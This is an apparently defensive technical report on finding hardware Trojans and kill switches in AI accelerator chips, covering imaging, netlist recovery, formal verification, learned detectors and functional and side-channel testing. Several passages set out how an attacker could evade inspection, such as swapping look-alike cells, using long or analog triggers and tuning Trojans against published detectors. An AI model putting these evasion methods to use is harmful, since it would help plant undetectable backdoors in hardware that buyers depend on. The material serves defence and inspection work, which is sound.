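Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed four chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the finished chips and the genuine design files. The chips were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, where a smaller number means a newer process with finer features.

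Nobody could add Trojans to the finished chips, so Moos changed the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. His colleagues then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were. For each chip, Moos made ten changes at random positions. Four imitated added cells, so the chip contained logic where the altered file had only filler. The other six imitated replaced cells. Across the four chips, he made 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells, or about 0.001 percent.

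The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also flagged 517 unchanged cells.

| Results of Puschner and colleagues | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area imaged (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
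| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The software needed 2 to 5 hours per chip, so nearly all the machine time went into imaging. The image of the 65 nm chip alone consists of 4,225 SEM pictures, according to Ruhr University Bochum. The imaged areas are far smaller than a single Rubin die, which measures roughly 800 mm².

Changing the files instead of the chips is a fair test of the comparison, because the software looks for mismatches, whichever side caused them. A bigger limitation is that the changes were chosen at random, and ten unrelated swaps don't make a working Trojan. A real Trojan would usually involve several cells, and the inspector needs to catch only one. At 28 nm the team missed half of the replaced cells. If each replaced cell had an independent 50 percent chance of escaping, a Trojan made of five would escape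 about 3 percent of the time (0.5<sup>5</sup>). But a competent attacker would pick the replacements that are hardest to see, so the chances would no longer be independent.

False alarms are less of a problem. Even on the 28 nm chip there was only about one for every 4,000 cells, and a person can check a few hundred images. Dirt is a bigger problem. Ruhr University Bochum reports that a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The inspector then can't see those cells and may have to prepare another chip to check them.

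The team hoped to catch the remaining changes with microscopes designed for chips, a clean room and machine learning. That would work if the three misses came from poor images, but not if some cells look the same.

### Cells that look alike

In March 2026, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalyzed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out which explanation was right. They focused on vias, the small vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots when the chip is photographed from behind. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and other random flaws.

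They then scored the difference between each pair of cell types as 1 minus the fraction of vias that line up. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25. A score of 0 means that all the vias line up.

The new method also uses a better test for each cell. Puschner and colleagues had checked whether a cell looked enough like its label, which required a similarity threshold. Dorschel and colleagues check whether another type in the library fits better. Dust that resembles a via worsens the fit for every type, so it rarely changes which one fits best.

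With this method they found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original team had missed. False alarms fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip. They rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software counted bright flaws in the pictures as vias. The older method had already found every replaced cell on the 65 nm chip, so an inspector would do best to have both methods. The reanalysis is weaker evidence than the original experiment because it wasn't a blind test. The researchers already knew which cells were different, and three of the six had worked on the first study.

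Their other result is more worrying for inspectors. They compared all cell types that have the same width but different functions, since a cell of another width would not fit in the same place. In the 28 nm library, five pairs had identical vias. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries each had one such pair. The 65 nm library had none, but its closest pairs scored only 0.03, and the method often confused the two cells in one of those pairs.

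Most of these look-alikes are logical opposites. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter flips it between one and zero. If an attacker replaces one with the other, the signal is reversed but the image looks the same. Some of these cells are also common. One of the five pairs at 28 nm includes a type that appears 5,379 times on the chip.

To show that this matters, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor core, so that it would give every program the highest level of access. This took three cell swaps in a 65 nm version and two in a 28 nm version, without moving any wires. They didn't manufacture either version, but inferred from existing pictures of the same cell types that the swaps would be invisible.

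Attackers could exploit this blind spot much more easily for some Trojans than for others. The altered processor has no trigger, so its behavior would expose the change as soon as a program succeeded in doing something forbidden. A version with a trigger would need many more replaced cells, as Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker would have to find look-alike cells in all the right places, and reversing a signal in most places would break the chip.

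Dorschel and colleagues think sharper images would remove only some of these errors. Better pictures would reduce mistakes between cells that differ slightly. But if two types have all their vias in the same positions, a via-based method can't tell them apart even with a perfect picture. Photographing the lowest wiring layer from the front would separate some pairs, such as an inverter and a NOR gate at 40 nm. It would do little to separate the opposites, because their contacts are in the same places on that layer too.

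They also found that cells look more alike in the newest process. The average score was 0.63 to 0.65 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nm. They expect the trend to continue as features shrink.

This argument is very strong against methods that rely only on vias and weaker against imaging in general. Dorschel and colleagues say that some of their zero-score pairs differ slightly in structure and that other kinds of imaging might tell them apart. The trend also depends on a single 28 nm library. However, current accelerators use much finer processes, and a buyer has no good reason to expect the cells in those chips to be easier to distinguish.

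Designers can address this problem by leaving out the look-alike cell types. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine types from their 28 nm design, the chip's area grew by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded types, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A state that imports chips can't make this choice, though it could ask the vendor which cell types a design uses.

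### Changes in doping

A factory can also alter a transistor without changing its shape, by changing its doping, the traces of other elements added to the silicon to control how each region conducts electricity. The wrong doping can leave a transistor permanently on or off while its outline, contacts and wiring all match the layout file, so ordinary SEM pictures do not show the change. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues described Trojans of this kind in 2013.

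In 2014 Sugawara and colleagues published a way to make differences in doping visible in an electron microscope. However, *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer because they need higher magnification. The paper concludes that finding doping changes is possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs.

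Dorschel and colleagues were hardly more optimistic in 2026. They expect that imaging the doping of a whole die would require more preparation, more microscope time and more sacrificed chips, and they recommend the technique only for selected areas. An inspector might use it on the circuits that handle encryption keys, but this would not reveal the doping anywhere else.

Altering the doping requires more from an attacker than swapping a standard cell. Someone with an hour's access to the layout file can swap a cell, and factory staff will then manufacture it without knowing. Altering the doping may mean departing from the factory's normal process, which is harder to do without colleagues noticing.

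### Leaving no room for a Trojan

Because inspection is so hard, some researchers have tried to prevent a factory from adding anything to a chip. If the designer fills every gap in the layout, there should be no room for a Trojan. Knechtel and colleagues tested this idea in a contest using a 7 nm process. Four teams totaling 23 designers tried to protect the layouts of six encryption circuits, and three attackers tried to insert 36 different Trojans. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080.

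The contest used only layout files, based on manufacturing rules created for academic research, and nobody made a chip. The organizers banned filler and spare cells because an attacker can remove fillers to make space.

The defenders shrank the layouts and rearranged the cells, filling more than 94 percent of the available positions in the best cases. One team left no run of 20 or more free positions in a circuit that had been about half empty. The attackers then made room by removing unnecessary components and shrinking oversized gates. In their most aggressive mode, they also moved the existing cells and were able to insert every Trojan into every protected layout.

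Most of the results were not ready for a factory, because they broke manufacturing rules and an attacker would first have to fix the violations. After the contest, the attackers improved their methods and tried again on the layouts of the three best teams. Of the 108 combinations of Trojan and layout, 18 now had no violations of any kind, compared with one before. Each attempt took only tens of minutes of computer time, so an attacker could make many attempts within a factory's schedule.

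A full layout is therefore a weak guarantee, and someone still has to inspect the chip. But it may make inspection easier, since an attacker who has to shrink and move existing cells leaves many more differences from the original file than one who fills a gap. The contest didn't test this, because the defenders never had to find anything in a photograph.

### X-rays

X-rays can show a chip's wiring in three dimensions without removing the layers. The sharpest method is ptychography. Researchers move a fine X-ray beam across the sample in overlapping steps, record how the X-rays scatter, and use a computer to combine the measurements into one picture. They repeat this from many angles to get a three-dimensional image.

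*SLS-2*, a paper on the upgrade of the Swiss Light Source, recounts that a team there imaged part of an Intel chip in 2017 at a resolution of 15 nanometers. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, that was too coarse for the transistors in modern chips. The team has since reached 4 nanometers, which is fine enough to compete with an electron microscope. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* attributes the improvement to shorter exposures and a better algorithm.

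The main problem is the small area each scan covers. The Intel region was 10 micrometers across, or about a tenth of the width of a human hair. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022), in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, imaged a cube 20 micrometers on a side in less than three hours. A square millimeter of chip would take 2,500 such cubes, or more than ten months at three hours each. The same team could take flat pictures at up to 273 square micrometers per second, which would cover a square millimeter in about an hour, but a flat picture shows all the wiring layers on top of one another.

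This kind of work also requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. A state without one would have to send its chips abroad and trust whoever runs the machine.

Laboratory equipment is improving but is still far behind. In February 2026, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, described a machine that NIST built around an ordinary electron microscope. The electron beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the sample, and the platinum gives off X-rays that pass through the chip to a detector. They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometers of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometers. The same region had taken about 240 hours with their previous detector. They estimate they could have got similar quality in less than two hours.

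That resolution was good enough for the chip's 160-nanometer wires, but much too coarse for an accelerator's finest parts. Fonseca and colleagues don't expect laboratory machines ever to match synchrotrons on resolution or speed.

Preparing a chip for X-ray imaging can destroy it, even though the X-rays themselves are non-destructive. The NIST team had to thin its sample until only six circuit layers and 8.6 micrometers of silicon remained, so the chip could not go back into a server. For now, X-rays are most useful for examining a small area that already seems suspicious, especially when the question is about wiring.

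### Infrared light through the back

Infrared imaging can leave the chip working. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about 1 micrometer, so a camera can photograph the circuitry through the back of the die. In 2023, hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang described a way to do this with the chip still on its board. A buyer could in principle check every chip this way and still use them all, which is impossible with a scanning electron microscope.

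But light of that wavelength can't separate features much smaller than half a micrometer in an ordinary microscope. On the 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues examined, the average standard cell was about 0.8 micrometers wide and tall, so most of its internal detail would be lost. On a Rubin GPU, a square half a micrometer on each side holds about 50 transistors. Vashistha and colleagues reject infrared as too coarse to catch small changes.

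Near-infrared imaging can expose crude tampering, such as a substituted die or a rearranged block of circuitry. Dorschel and colleagues cite proposals to make it more useful by building tiny optical markers into standard cells or fillers, so that each type looks different in near-infrared light. A buyer would have to persuade the designer to add the markers before manufacture.

### Stacked memory, several dies and power wiring on the back

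Puschner and colleagues worked with single dies whose wiring was all on the front. An AI accelerator is more complicated, and how much harder it would be to image must largely be inferred from how each method works.

A stack of twelve memory chips requires at least twelve separate imaging jobs. Technicians would have to pull the stack apart or grind through it, and grinding down to one chip destroys those above it. Infrared light won't get far because the metal in the outermost chip blocks the view of the rest. X-rays can pass through the whole stack, but it is far thicker than the samples that researchers have imaged in fine detail, so technicians would probably have to cut out a small piece first.

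Most memory consists of identical storage cells, so inspectors should be able to spot a cell that differs from its neighbors even without a layout file. The control logic does not repeat in this way, so it needs a full comparison with the layout.

When a package contains several dies, they may sit at slightly different heights, so polishing that suits one could ruin another. Technicians would probably have to separate the dies and prepare each on its own. The backs of the processor dies usually face the lid, so infrared imaging should still work once the lid is off, but it won't show the wiring between the dies, which runs through the package base underneath. That wiring is much coarser than the wiring inside a die, so commercial X-ray machines may be good enough to image much of it. Fonseca and colleagues say these machines typically resolve 300 nanometers to 1 micrometer.

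Power wiring on the back of the chip could be the most serious obstacle. Infrared imaging and the quick SEM method both need bare silicon on the back, but chipmakers have begun to move the wires that supply power there. These wires would block infrared light wherever they ran. To reach the transistors, technicians would have to strip metal layers containing the same mixture of materials that makes work from the front so slow. X-rays would still get through, but they are the slowest way to cover a whole die.

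## Judging a design when the chip's designer is suspected

Comparing a chip with its layout file can't reveal a backdoor that the designer put in the file. A buyer who suspects the designer therefore has to examine the design itself to find out what the circuits do and whether a chip without a backdoor would need them.

The buyer can try to judge the design alone, without anyone's permission, by reconstructing the netlist from images of the chip. But the chips reconstructed in published work are far smaller than an AI accelerator. The vendor could also disclose its source code and layout file, and the buyer could check that they describe the chip on sale. This would make the job much easier, but vendors have good commercial reasons to refuse.

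### Recovering the netlist from images

Recovering a netlist, the list of a chip's gates and the connections between them, takes images of every layer, because a circuit's function depends on its wiring as much as on its gates. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 publications on this kind of work and describes the usual steps. Software compares the lowest layers with pictures of known standard cells to identify and locate each gate. If the buyer has no pictures of the factory's cells, analysts must first find repeating shapes and work out from the transistors what each one does. Software then traces the wires through the metal layers to find how the gates are connected.

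Errors do more harm here than in a comparison with a layout file. An inspector who has the file will see a misread cell as a mismatch and can check it, but without the file the misread cell goes into the netlist unnoticed. Software that traced 99.999 percent of connections correctly would still get 1,000 wrong on a chip with 100 million of them. Karadağ and colleagues consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic and expect people to keep correcting the output by hand.

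The finished netlist contains a huge number of unlabeled gates. According to *RTLREX* (2026), a paper on turning netlists back into readable code, design software preserves what a circuit computes but can obscure its arithmetic and control structure. Analysts recover that structure gradually. They group gates into modules by looking for gates that are densely connected, physically close or share control signals. The circuits for each bit of a 32-bit number, for instance, usually look alike, which helps software group them. Analysts then try to match each module to a library of known parts, such as adders and counters. If they suspect that a module is an adder, software can often prove it. *CRESS* (2026) describes the process as exploratory, with steps that follow no fixed order and depend heavily on the chip.

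Human judgment matters most at the end, in deciding what the assembled modules are for. Karadağ and colleagues found that researchers have barely explored this step, and that the only published proposal is for experts to do it by hand. *I see an IC* (2024), a study of how people solve such problems, mentions tools that draw the recovered circuit as an interactive diagram, but the analyst still has to interpret it. Identifying a backdoor takes this kind of interpretation because a counter that tracks memory errors can have the same gates as one that counts down to a shutdown. The analyst has to follow the counter's connections to learn which it is.

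The largest public examples are far smaller than an AI accelerator. Puschner and colleagues checked nearly 1.5 million cells on their 28 nm chip, but they had the layout file and did not trace the wires. In *ADVERSARIAL*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026) searched a netlist with 9.87 million nodes (simplified gates), but it came straight from design software and had no imaging errors. They say modern chips have hundreds of millions to tens of billions of gates.

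Published methods also lag behind current manufacturing. Karadağ and colleagues found that most work on recovering netlists from silicon deals with 180 to 28 nm processes. Only four publications cover the transistor type introduced around 2012, and none covers the type that followed around 2022. Nearly all methods for analyzing netlists assume the netlist has no errors. When Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce published results, they succeeded for only seven of the 187 papers, mostly because the researchers had not released the necessary code or data.

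Government laboratories may be well ahead of this. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues say that national security agencies and their suppliers do much of the practical work. They add that an agency that hires a contractor can't check the result independently, because the contractor's tools and data are proprietary, so a buyer might have to trust the contractor's word instead of the chip vendor's.

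A well-equipped state could more realistically recover the netlist of a few selected areas, such as the circuits that check firmware signatures or handle encryption keys. It might well find a backdoor there, but it could not rule out one elsewhere on the die.

### Checking a disclosed design

Engineers write a chip's source code in a language that looks like a programming language. Design software converts the code into a netlist of logic gates and then arranges the gates into a layout file. A vendor willing to disclose its design would hand over all three, and the buyer would have to check that each matches the next and that the layout matches the manufactured chip. Otherwise the vendor could show the buyer clean source code and sell a different chip.

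*Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (Behnam, 2018) explains how inspectors can compare the source code with the netlist by equivalence checking. Software gives both versions the same inputs and connects each pair of corresponding outputs to a gate that produces a one whenever they differ. A program called a solver then looks for any input that would produce a one. If it proves that no such input exists, the two versions behave identically. The proof covers every combination of inputs without testing each one, so a trigger that depends on 64 wires can't go undetected just because it has too many combinations to test.

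Inspectors can compare the netlist with the layout using software that works out the connections from the shapes in the layout file. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must also check that the layout contains no extra analog circuitry, which a list of logic gates would not show. Inspectors could instead rerun the vendor's design software to see whether it produces the same layout. But the software may give a different result each time, so a mismatch would not prove cheating. Running it also takes a lot of computing power. Baker and colleagues cite 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel on a single modern design.

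The last comparison, between layout and silicon, requires imaging the chips, which destroys them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly proposes that international inspectors evaluate the design and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips follow it.

Once all three comparisons succeed, somebody still has to examine the source code for a backdoor. This is far easier than examining a recovered netlist because the code is divided into modules and its signals have names, although a dishonest designer would choose innocent-sounding names.

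### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a certain property. One kind, equivalence checking, can show that the netlist does what the source code specifies. But if the designer wrote a Trojan into the source code, the netlist will contain it too, and the check will pass.

To search the source code itself, the buyer has to write rules for what the chip must never do, such as let an encryption key affect any output pin. Software then either proves that the chip obeys the rule for every possible input or produces an example in which it doesn't. The proof for this rule covers only output pins, so a circuit that leaked the key by varying the chip's power use could pass. The buyer would need to think of that possibility and write a separate rule for it.

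A kill switch is even harder to exclude this way. A buyer can't demand that the chip never stop, because untampered chips stop when they overheat and slow down to save power. The property being checked would have to list every legitimate reason for stopping, and the vendor is the one who knows them. Behnam notes that translating security aims into exact requirements takes expertise in both security and verification, and that there is no clear criterion for when enough has been checked. Popryho and colleagues write that formal methods cannot establish that an entire chip is free of Trojans.

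*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents a partial way around this problem, tested on encryption circuits rather than AI chips. The method relies on the fact that such a circuit's result should depend only on its current input, not on anything it did earlier. Software compares two identical copies of the design that receive the same input but can each start in any internal state. A Trojan's counter might be one tick from its limit in one copy and just starting in the other. If the software proves that the copies always behave alike, no timer or secret sequence of earlier inputs can set off a Trojan. A further check looks for parts of the design that the inputs never influence.

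The method caught every Trojan in 28 infected designs from Trust-Hub, a public collection of test circuits. Some of the Trojans leaked keys through power use or radio signals, and nobody had to describe these leaks in advance. Each proof took one to three seconds on a desktop computer. The clean versions of the designs passed after engineers resolved two false alarms.

This is unusually good evidence, because it rules out a whole class of Trojans instead of just failing to find one. That class excludes Trojans triggered by a single input. Both copies receive that input and misbehave in the same way, so the method detects no difference. Duque Antón and colleagues left three designs with this type of Trojan out of their tests. They also left processors to future work, since a processor's behavior is supposed to depend on what it did before. Some arithmetic units in an AI accelerator might behave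 independently of earlier events, as the method requires, but its schedulers and memory controllers would not, because they have to keep track of those events.

Baker and colleagues describe formal verification as labor-intensive and difficult to apply to complex hardware. They expect that progress in AI could make it cheaper and extend it to more designs, but someone would still have to decide what to prove.

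### Automated detectors

Other software looks for circuitry that resembles a Trojan, without proving anything about it. Behnam describes two early examples. FANCI flagged wires that rarely affect an output, since a trigger is meant to stay inactive. VeriTrust looked for inputs that ordinary tests never exercise. Three of VeriTrust's developers then designed a Trojan called DeTrust, which spread its trigger over several clock cycles so that each piece looked ordinary, and both detectors missed it. Any published detector has this weakness, because an attacker can download it and keep adjusting the Trojan until the detector no longer flags it.

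Newer detectors learn from examples what to look for. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues, 2025) counts 21 publications on these AI techniques in hardware design and security in 2023 and about 250 in 2025. It also notes that public hardware code to train on is scarce.

Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues (2025), in *SALTY*, treat a netlist as a graph, a network of points and links, and train a neural network to classify each wire by the gates around it. On 16 Trust-Hub circuits, it found 98.5 percent of the Trojan wires and wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of the clean ones. They tested it on circuits unlike those it had trained on, and they criticize several rivals for not doing so. But the result depends heavily on how large a neighborhood the network examines. The share of Trojan wires it found fell to 70 percent with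 a smaller neighborhood and to 91 percent with a larger one. An inspector looking for an unknown Trojan would not know which size to choose.

In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) detect Trojans with language models that read source code, so a buyer could use their detector only if the vendor disclosed the code. They had GPT-4.1 insert Trojans into about 4,000 clean designs and removed comments and names that would have given the Trojans away. In the best cases, 99 percent of the modules the detector flagged contained Trojans, and it found 99 percent of the modules with Trojans. GPT-4o, without special training for the task, judged 94 percent of the modules correctly. Both GPT models are far behind those available in late 2026, so a current model would probably do better.

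However, about 80 percent of the modules in this test contained Trojans, so a program that flagged every module would have been right about four times out of five. The published figures imply that the detector raised a false alarm on roughly 4 percent of clean modules. If only one module in 10,000 had a Trojan, which is still a high estimate for a real chip, inspectors would get about 400 false alarms for each Trojan.

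Popryho and colleagues' software needs no training examples. It learns which connections are common in the design under inspection and ranks the nodes by how unusual they are. In the netlist with 9.87 million nodes, 171 belonged to Trojans. Inspectors would have found 90 percent of these by examining the top 10 percent of the list, or 987,000 nodes, which would take one engineer about eight years at one node a minute. The other 17 Trojan nodes were further down the list. An inspector can stop at the first convincing piece of a backdoor, but would have to check the whole list to rule one out.

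### Why the alarms pile up

Even a detector much better than these would overwhelm its users with false alarms on a large chip. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of clean cells, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms on a chip with 100 million cells. If the chip contained a Trojan made of 100 cells and the detector caught them all, about one alarm in a thousand would be real. A clean chip would produce nearly the same number of alarms, so the buyer could learn almost nothing from the total about whether a Trojan is present.

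Checking 100,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours, or four years for one engineer. A state could afford that. An AI accelerator contains many copies of the same blocks, so the engineers could also save time by clearing one copy and proving the others identical. Recognizing the 100 malicious cells among the false alarms would be harder, because the designer has arranged those cells to look harmless. At the 1.9 percent rate that Mahfuz and colleagues measured, there would be 1.9 million false alarms instead.

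Results will probably be worse on a real accelerator than on the test circuits. Many Trust-Hub circuits are tiny, and one of the larger ones that Mahfuz and colleagues used has only about 8,400 nodes. Popryho and colleagues point out that the Trust-Hub circuits also lack test logic, the circuitry added so that a factory can check each chip. Like a trigger, test logic is rarely active and connects to the rest of the chip in unusual ways. Real chips have a lot of it, which would cause many more false alarms.

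The Trojans are also unrepresentative. For example, a single language model wrote those that Xiao and colleagues used, so a detector may learn patterns peculiar to that model. When they ran an older graph-based detector, GNN4TJ, on their data, it classified only 27 percent of the modules correctly. They had an interest in beating it, but such a low score still suggests that a detector can fail badly on unfamiliar designs.

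These programs still help experts decide where to look first, but a scan that finds nothing convincing is weak evidence that the designer was honest.

### Telling a backdoor from a bug

Nvidia's open-source NVDLA, a published design for a small AI accelerator, shows how hard it can be to tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature or an honest mistake. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used language models to examine the module that receives configuration commands and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. In simulation, they sent the module 31 commands. It forwarded 30 to their intended units without checking whether the sender had permission, and the other had an address that belonged to no unit. The command format has no field for the sender's privileges.

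Hasan and colleagues don't call this a vulnerability in every product that uses the design, because the chip around the module may already block untrusted senders, making a second check redundant. But an inspector who found the same module in an imported chip, and already distrusted the designer, could easily describe it as a way in for attackers. To find out whether it is, the inspector would have to examine everything that can send the module a command.

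Debug ports and test modes raise the same difficulty. Researchers have found undocumented functions in commercial chips whose purpose isn't always clear. Popryho and colleagues recommend removing test logic from the netlist before their software scans it, to reduce false alarms. That makes sense for a company checking a block from an outside supplier, but a buyer who suspects the chip's designer would leave one of the best places to hide a backdoor unchecked.

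A careful attacker might prefer a deliberate bug to an obvious Trojan. A permission check that fails in one rare situation needs no suspicious extra circuitry, and honest engineers have made many similar mistakes. Some evidence can still point toward intent. For example, a circuit that activates only when it receives a particular 64-bit number, found in no manual, is hard to explain as an accident. The design's revision history could also show who added a circuit and what reason they gave, although a dishonest vendor could alter that history.

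Buyers can often leave open whether the designer meant harm, but they need to know whether someone could misuse the circuit and whether the vendor can disable it permanently. They should ask for the same fix either way. Intent matters mainly when they are deciding whether to trust the rest of the chip or accuse the vendor in public.

### The trade-secret objection

Almost every method here works better with the vendor's source code, and some don't work at all without it. A vendor will object that the code and layout file are its most valuable secrets. A rival state that buys accelerators usually wants to build its own, and its inspectors would learn how the best ones work. They might also find accidental flaws and use them against the vendor's other customers.

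The vendor may not be free to disclose everything. Its chips contain blocks it licenses from other companies, and the cell library often belongs to the factory. Xiao and colleagues used an educational cell library in their experiments because using a factory's library might have broken a confidentiality agreement. Export controls could also stop a willing vendor from showing an advanced design to a foreign government.

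Controlled conditions could reduce the risk. The inspectors might work in a guarded room, on computers with no outside connection, and take away only their conclusions. Baker and colleagues suggest technology that would let software check a design without revealing it to the inspectors, but warn that this is secure only if there are other reasons to trust the equipment the software runs on. If the computers in the room contained the suspected vendor's chips, the buyer would again be relying on that vendor.

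Baker and colleagues also argue that disclosing its designs may harm a vendor less than it first appears. Thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the design information for leading AI chips, and a vendor that opened its designs might gain customers who trust its products more. The theft argument seems weaker for a new chip, whose design may still be secret and is worth the most. The strength of the sales argument depends on how much business the vendor would otherwise lose.

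As a compromise, the vendor could disclose only the part of the chip that checks firmware and holds keys. That part is small enough for inspectors to examine closely, and perhaps to verify formally, and it reveals little about how the chip performs its calculations. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would have to confirm that it controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy. To do that, they would need to trace its connections into circuitry the vendor has kept secret. A kill switch in that circuitry might also work independently of the disclosed part.

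## Testing and measuring a running chip

A buyer who can't get the design can still test the chip while it runs. Functional testing means giving the chip inputs and checking its outputs. Side-channel measurement means recording its power use, timing or radio emissions while it works. Neither needs the vendor's cooperation, and most forms leave the chip usable, so a buyer could check every unit instead of a sample. Trojans are hard to detect this way because they are dormant nearly all the time, and a dormant Trojan changes none of the outputs and uses almost no power.

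### Guessing the trigger

Factories use functional tests to find manufacturing defects. A broken wire affects the results for many inputs, so a modest set of tests will usually reveal it. But a Trojan's designer can choose a trigger condition that those tests never produce. Jain, Zhou and Guin point out in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* that the factory often runs the tests itself, so a dishonest factory knows which conditions to avoid.

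A buyer can test an accelerator by running calculations with known answers. If N randomly chosen calculations all come out right, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that the chip gets fewer than about 3/N of such calculations wrong. For a trillion calculations, that limit is about 3 in a trillion. Such testing would expose a Trojan that constantly introduces small errors, and a few weeks of heavy use would expose a crude timer that stops the chip after ten days.

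A month of testing would almost certainly not expose a Trojan that activates on one particular 64-bit number. Trying all 2<sup>64</sup> numbers at a billion a second would take about 585 years, so a month of testing would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of finding the right one.

A state that had bought 10,000 chips could divide the possible trigger values among them and try them all in about three weeks, provided every chip had the Trojan and the testers knew where to send the values. But each extra bit in the trigger doubles the work, and the attacker needs only a few more gates to add it. With a 128-bit trigger, the same 10,000 chips would need about 10<sup>18</sup> years.

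The attacker also has reason to choose a long trigger to avoid setting off the Trojan by accident. If 100,000 chips each handled a billion random 64-bit numbers a second, one would come across a 64-bit trigger about every two days.

Instead of guessing, engineers who have the netlist can work out which wires rarely change and generate inputs that change them. A buyer without the netlist can't identify these wires. Behnam describes a method called MERO that activates each rare wire several times, to improve the odds that all the wires in a trigger will be active at once. Jain and colleagues describe another method, which targets triggers that depend on a single wire and also catches some that depend on several. Its developers didn't target the larger triggers directly because there are too many possible combinations. A chip with a million suitable wires has about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> possible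 groups of four.

A Trojan can trigger without any particular input by counting ticks of the chip's clock. A 56-bit counter that advances a billion times a second takes about 2.3 years to reach its limit. The buyer can't speed this up much, because the counter runs at the speed of the chip. Setting the server's date forward helps only if the Trojan gets the date from the server.

A trigger can also be a sequence. Three 32-bit commands in a particular order are as hard to guess as a 96-bit number. Engineers normally use a scan chain to avoid testing long sequences. This is a test circuit that connects the chip's flip-flops (cells that each store one bit) so that a tester can set them directly. The tester can't directly set flip-flops that are left out of the chain. According to Jain and colleagues, a factory that adds a Trojan will leave out the Trojan's flip-flops, partly because including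 them would make the chip fail its tests.

The A2 Trojan, which needed as little as one gate, has an analog trigger. A tiny capacitor gains a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches, and the charge slowly leaks away. The Trojan activates only if the wire switches often enough for the charge to build up. A list of input values can't cover this trigger, because it also depends on the rate of switching. Other triggers could respond to a voltage, a radio signal or a network message.

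### Looking for undocumented commands

Testing is much better at finding undocumented commands. Most chips have a test port, whose command codes are normally 4 to 32 bits long. A tester can try all 256 codes of an 8-bit port almost instantly. A 32-bit port has about 4.3 billion codes, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 50 days.

This search is a form of fuzzing, which means sending a system unexpected inputs to see how it reacts. Behnam notes that ordinary design tests may skip such inputs. The tester looks for any response the manual doesn't explain, such as an unusual error, a delay or a request for a key. The key may be far too long to guess, but the tester can discover that the command exists without it.

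A careful designer can prevent this by making the chip respond to a wrong key exactly as it would to a nonexistent command. The tester then has to guess the command and the key together, so a 32-bit command with a 128-bit key is as hard to find as a 160-bit trigger. Fuzzing therefore works best on undocumented functions that nobody tried very hard to hide from tests.

Accelerators are also harder to search than simple chips. Software controls them mainly by writing values to registers, which are small storage locations with their own addresses. An accelerator with a million 32-bit registers would have about 4.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> possible single writes, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 136 years. A tester can look for undocumented addresses much more quickly, but finding a register doesn't show what it does.

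### Measuring power, timing and radio emissions

Side-channel measurement is meant to detect a Trojan without activating it. Each transistor a Trojan adds leaks a little current even when idle and uses more when it switches. The extra switching also adds to the chip's radio emissions and heat. A Trojan's trigger has to connect to the wires it monitors, which slows their signals slightly.

The inspector starts with several chips believed to be clean, perhaps because a laboratory has imaged others from the same batch and found nothing. Each chip runs the same program at the same temperature while instruments record, for example, its power use. These recordings show how much clean chips normally differ, since no factory can make two chips exactly alike. The inspector then measures the other chips and looks for any outside that range.

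Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues introduced this approach in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). They tested it on simulated power measurements, not manufactured chips, and detected Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the circuit around them. They warned that finding smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to the chips' design, and Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors.

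An inspector can detect a Trojan only if its signal stands out from both the normal variation between chips and the noise in the measurements:

T > k × √(V² + M²/N)

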